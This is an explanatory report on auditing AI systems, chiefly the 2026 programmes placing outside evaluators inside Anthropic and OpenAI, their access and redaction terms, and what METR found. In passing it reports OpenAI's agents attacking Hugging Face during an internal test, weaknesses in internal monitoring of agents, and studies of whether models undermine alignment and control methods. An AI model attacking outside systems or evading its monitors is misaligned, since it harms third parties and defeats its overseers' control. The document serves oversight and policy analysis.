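impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Auditors must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but they don't need to be accredited.

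For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Metcalf and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that fears a bad audit result can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider can't check this without seeing how recruiters use the tool.

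The city did little to find out. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. Accrediting auditors would not have fixed these problems, because most employers never hired one.

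### Is it too early to accredit AI auditors?

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the British government considered accrediting the firms that test and audit AI, but concluded that the standards an accreditor would need did not yet exist. It chose to start with individual auditors instead. A group of experts would write a code of ethics and a list of skills for them, which could lead to professional certification. The government also planned an £11 million fund for 2026 to develop better ways of testing AI.

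Accreditation faces a measurement problem. According to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, government evaluators from several countries were still working in 2026 on how to make evaluations comparable. An accreditor that approved today's methods could also discourage better ones, because a certifier that has passed an assessment has little reason to change what it does. NTIA notes that strict credentials might also shut out some of the few people able to do the work.

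But much of what an accreditor checks has little to do with measurement. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids a certifier to advise its client, whatever the product. An accreditor could already check that an AI auditor discloses its funding, keeps staff who are seeking a job with a client off that client's audit, handles complaints, and reports the limits on its access. AISI found that government evaluators also agree on some rules for reporting, such as describing each evaluation separately and stating how uncertain the results are.

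Starting with conduct is the better option, provided the certificate makes its limits clear. Customers could easily read "accredited AI auditor" as a promise that the auditor's findings are right. An accreditor could avoid this by accrediting firms for specific tasks. The methods for calculating an impact ratio or checking that a log is complete are settled enough to accredit now, but the methods for judging whether a chatbot harms its users' mental health are not.

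Accreditors can also test an auditor's skill without first agreeing on the best method. Laboratories that analyse blood or water regularly receive test samples whose contents are known to the organiser, and have to report what they find. An accreditor could similarly give evaluators a chatbot with five planted faults and let them use any method they liked. If a good evaluator finds each fault 80% of the time and a poor one 30%, requiring at least three faults would pass the good evaluator 94% of the time and the poor one 16%. Evaluators would probably try harder if they knew it was a test, so the accreditor would do better to have a cooperating company hire them for what looks like an ordinary job.

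## What evaluators inside AI companies could see and publish in 2026

Evaluators can't find problems in systems or records they never see. Until 2026, most outside evaluators sent questions to a model shortly before its release and saw little of how the company trained it, used it internally or monitored it. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside evaluators work inside the company. Embedded evaluators see much more, but they depend on the company for a desk, a laptop and permission to stay. The first programmes are therefore a test of whether evaluators can have deep access and still publish what they find.

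### From the Hugging Face breach to the September pledges

The first pilot took place in March 2026, before the summer's incidents. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

The Hugging Face breach in July strengthened the case for such access. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an evaluator who waited for a finished model would have been too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument and adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An outsider with access only to the model can't tell, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every place staff use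 it.

After the breach, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues note. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR fairly called the result a "brief independent investigation". It gave the public an outside account of how OpenAI's agents behaved, but under those limits the investigators could easily have missed something important.

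In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. ITPro reports that OpenAI calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and describes its own commitment under it as independent assessment of its safety controls. A company could meet that commitment without giving evaluators employee-like access.

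On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

1. AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
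2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security and intellectual property. Evaluators can speak directly to its board.
4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
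5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Sensitive customer data can stay off limits.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Later that week, Anthropic announced terms that gave up much of that control, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

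Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and nearly as much access as an employee. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and six of its people have Anthropic laptops and office space.

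SecureBio, the biology nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic could therefore block a damaging review, and the chance of moving up a tier gives SecureBio a reason not to write one. Published criteria for moving up would reduce that pressure, especially if they covered only security and competence.

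OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the methods that OpenAI uses to align and control them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
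- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives a period of six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug their training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings.

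The table compares the main terms with what the letter's signatories wanted.

| | Open letter | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Several independent organisations | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and must approve Transluce's individual staff |
| Staff interviews | Candid, one to one | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo: staff approved by OpenAI; it can propose others |
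| Systems | Equal to senior risk assessors' access | Roughly equal to Anthropic's risk assessment teams', without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Apollo: agreed models, code and training records. METR: copies of the model, and records, from one training run. Transluce: a handful of models and selected tests. Goodfire: model internals |
| Duration | Not specified | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks |
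| Redaction | Temporary, for listed reasons | Narrow categories | Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto | None | None over findings | Apollo and Transluce reach their own conclusions, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | Direct access to the board | METR can contest redactions publicly | Transluce can go to executives and a board safety committee. Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions |

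Anthropic's terms come close to the letter's standard, but only one organisation is in the top tier, and the signatories wanted a variety of viewpoints. OpenAI has brought in more organisations but given each less access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

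Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A six-week review of selected tests falls well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised, though starting small is reasonable for a pilot because both sides have to learn how to handle sensitive material.

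The restriction on internal-only models could keep important findings from the public. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and if it turned out to be far more deceptive than the released ones, Transluce couldn't publish the result. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still receive the full findings, so OpenAI's managers couldn't keep them from the board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but a team that helps a company debug its training is partly assessing its own work if it later judges the resulting model.

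Transluce has a term that deserves copying, under which it can ask for more access as its work proceeds, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce reports what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's motive for a refusal, but a published list would let readers see whether the refusals cluster around one subject.

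### OpenAI's attestation rule

Employees often know about undocumented problems. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo can speak to staff OpenAI has approved, but if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (OpenAI calls this "attestation") or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

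Requiring some corroboration is reasonable, because an engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story, and an auditor shouldn't publish a passing remark as a finding. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. If an employee mentioned that a monitor was off for a week in June, and June was outside the agreed period, Apollo couldn't look at the June records. If OpenAI declined to confirm the remark, readers would learn that it had refused to attest to something, but perhaps not what. A better rule would let evaluators see any record that would confirm or refute an employee's statement. This would keep hearsay out of reports without letting the company decide which statements can be confirmed.

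Anthropic's arrangement is looser. The company encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

How freely employees talk also depends on what they think will happen to them. By mid-November OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", and argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get real employee-level access and aren't just hired for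 a specific job.

OpenAI disputes that its programme is closed. It told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. The dismissals are weak evidence of a retreat. The three employees voiced their worry about evaluators publicly after losing their jobs, so the timing doesn't show that they were fired for it. Even Mowshowitz, a fierce critic of OpenAI, described the company in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as "feeling forced" to fire them, which suggests that it believed it had cause.

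Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make remaining staff more careful. An employee who speaks to an evaluator from a list that OpenAI approved knows that OpenAI could work out who said what. The open letter's signatories want candid conversations with staff, but the protection from retaliation they describe covers only evaluators. A written promise not to punish employees for talking to an evaluator in good faith would place little burden on a company, and an outside body could hear complaints about breaches.

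### What METR found at Anthropic

OpenAI's new assessments had produced no public findings by early December, so the evidence on results comes mostly from METR's work at Anthropic. Some of that evidence emerged before METR had examined any files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR.

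METR has also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to do so by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a survey of how people used the model. The survey had too few responses, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on evidence from other sources, including its own tests.

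In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend could do catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

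On 5 November METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

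This bore directly on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a level of acceleration as an early warning. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read it as showing that Anthropic had since crossed the threshold. An evaluator inside a company had publicly questioned how the company applied its own safety rule, which is what supporters of embedding hoped for.

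However, readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR said that Anthropic had redacted from the public version some of the key findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't see why METR doesn't expect a shortage of computing power to slow the research down.

The two autumn reviews also show that a company's formal rights are a poor guide to what the public will learn. METR did the October review under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole text. Anthropic redacted nothing, although METR made minor changes in response to its comments. For the November review Anthropic had a right of redaction, and it redacted important evidence. It probably had more to remove in November because METR had deeper access. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November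 team had extensive internal data on a commercially sensitive subject.

The November terms also let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it had announced three weeks earlier, in October, limited redactions to narrow categories. METR had started the work months before, which may explain the difference.

METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, but they published only a broad summary of a 61-page report and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

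### Trade secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to redact. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could unintentionally carry an idea from one to the other. An evaluator who explained exactly how Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress might help a rival do the same. Attackers could also steal information from evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

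Embedding can reduce some of these risks, because an evaluator who works on a company laptop in a company office does not need to copy files to an outside organisation's servers. Charnock and colleagues also suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. They accept that evaluators on site will still come across more secrets by accident than remote testers.

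The harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If the bottleneck analysis showed that only a shortage of computing power was keeping Anthropic from much faster progress, both its competitors and the public would want to know.

A time limit would help with facts like that. The open letter's signatories accept redactions for intellectual property but want them to be temporary. An account of research bottlenecks in October 2026 will probably lose most of its commercial value within a year or two, but historians of the period and anyone checking METR's forecasts will still want to read it. If a secret stays sensitive for longer, the company could show the full report to someone else who can act on it. OpenAI will do this with its board committee, but a board also has a duty to the organisation whose conduct is in question. Charnock and colleagues recommend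 going to a government body if a serious concern remains unresolved.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI broke its own safety policy, because publishing that wouldn't help attackers. Giving OpenAI a set deadline to fix security flaws before publication, and publishing other findings without delay, would cover both cases.

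### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the programme as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security firm, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

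The numbers support Krell. Anthropic's wider search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million records. If METR's six people each read one a minute for 40 hours a week, those records alone would take them about 12 years. They will have to read a sample or rely on AI agents like the ones Greenblatt had so much trouble with. If they use Anthropic's own models for this, the reviewing models might also share blind spots with the models under review.

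The legal difference seems more important than the difference in staff numbers. US bank examiners work for public agencies, and a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings. METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. Anthropic has promised not to veto METR's findings, and METR takes no money from the company, but neither fact obliges Anthropic to renew the arrangement.

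Unlike a bank examiner, METR can tell the public that a company may have crossed its own warning threshold. Examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, and depositors rarely learn what is in them. But an examiner who found something comparable would tell the bank and the regulator, which could order the bank to act, while METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act. A system that combined METR's publication rights with an examiner's legal powers would be stronger than either, and the two roles are compatible.

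Charnock and colleagues propose bringing embedded evaluation closer to that model without waiting for a law. They recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents. A company would have to explain any refusal of access to the evaluator, name a senior employee responsible for responding, and publish a plan for acting on the recommendations. An ongoing presence at Anthropic could develop into this arrangement. OpenAI's fixed pilots are further from it, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

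### How little of this work measures effects on the public

Most of the embedded work concerns what happens before a model is released to the public or inside the company. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR's November assessment covered research at Anthropic. The section of Anthropic's risk report that METR reviewed in October covers external use, but only as a possible source of catastrophe.

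Starting there makes sense because companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, and outsiders have no other way to examine that use, whereas anyone can test a public chatbot. The July breach also showed that an internal test can harm people outside the company.

But outsiders can't see how people use that chatbot or what its classifiers miss, and the records that would show this are inside the companies too. Some of the planned work deals more directly with risks to the public. SecureBio's review concerns weapons that a customer might try to build. OpenAI's September paper also named its safeguards against misuse as an area for assessors to test, including whether users can get around them. Even these reviews would measure whether a safeguard can fail in a test, not how often people are harmed.

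The access terms make that second measurement difficult. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, and the open letter's signatories accept a similar exception for sensitive data. In the threshold example, METR therefore couldn't read a random sample of the chatbot's 10 million monthly conversations, even with good access otherwise. The exception protects users, who never agreed to let an outside organisation read their conversations about health or marriage.

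An embedded evaluator could still learn a lot without reading anyone's conversations. It could run the other checks from the threshold example, using planted cases and stored scores. It could also choose the questions a system like Clio answers about real conversations, and check how the company set the minimum group size. METR's role at Anthropic covers the company's risks, incidents and practices, which seems broad enough to include these checks. The tasks OpenAI has set its four evaluators do not include them.
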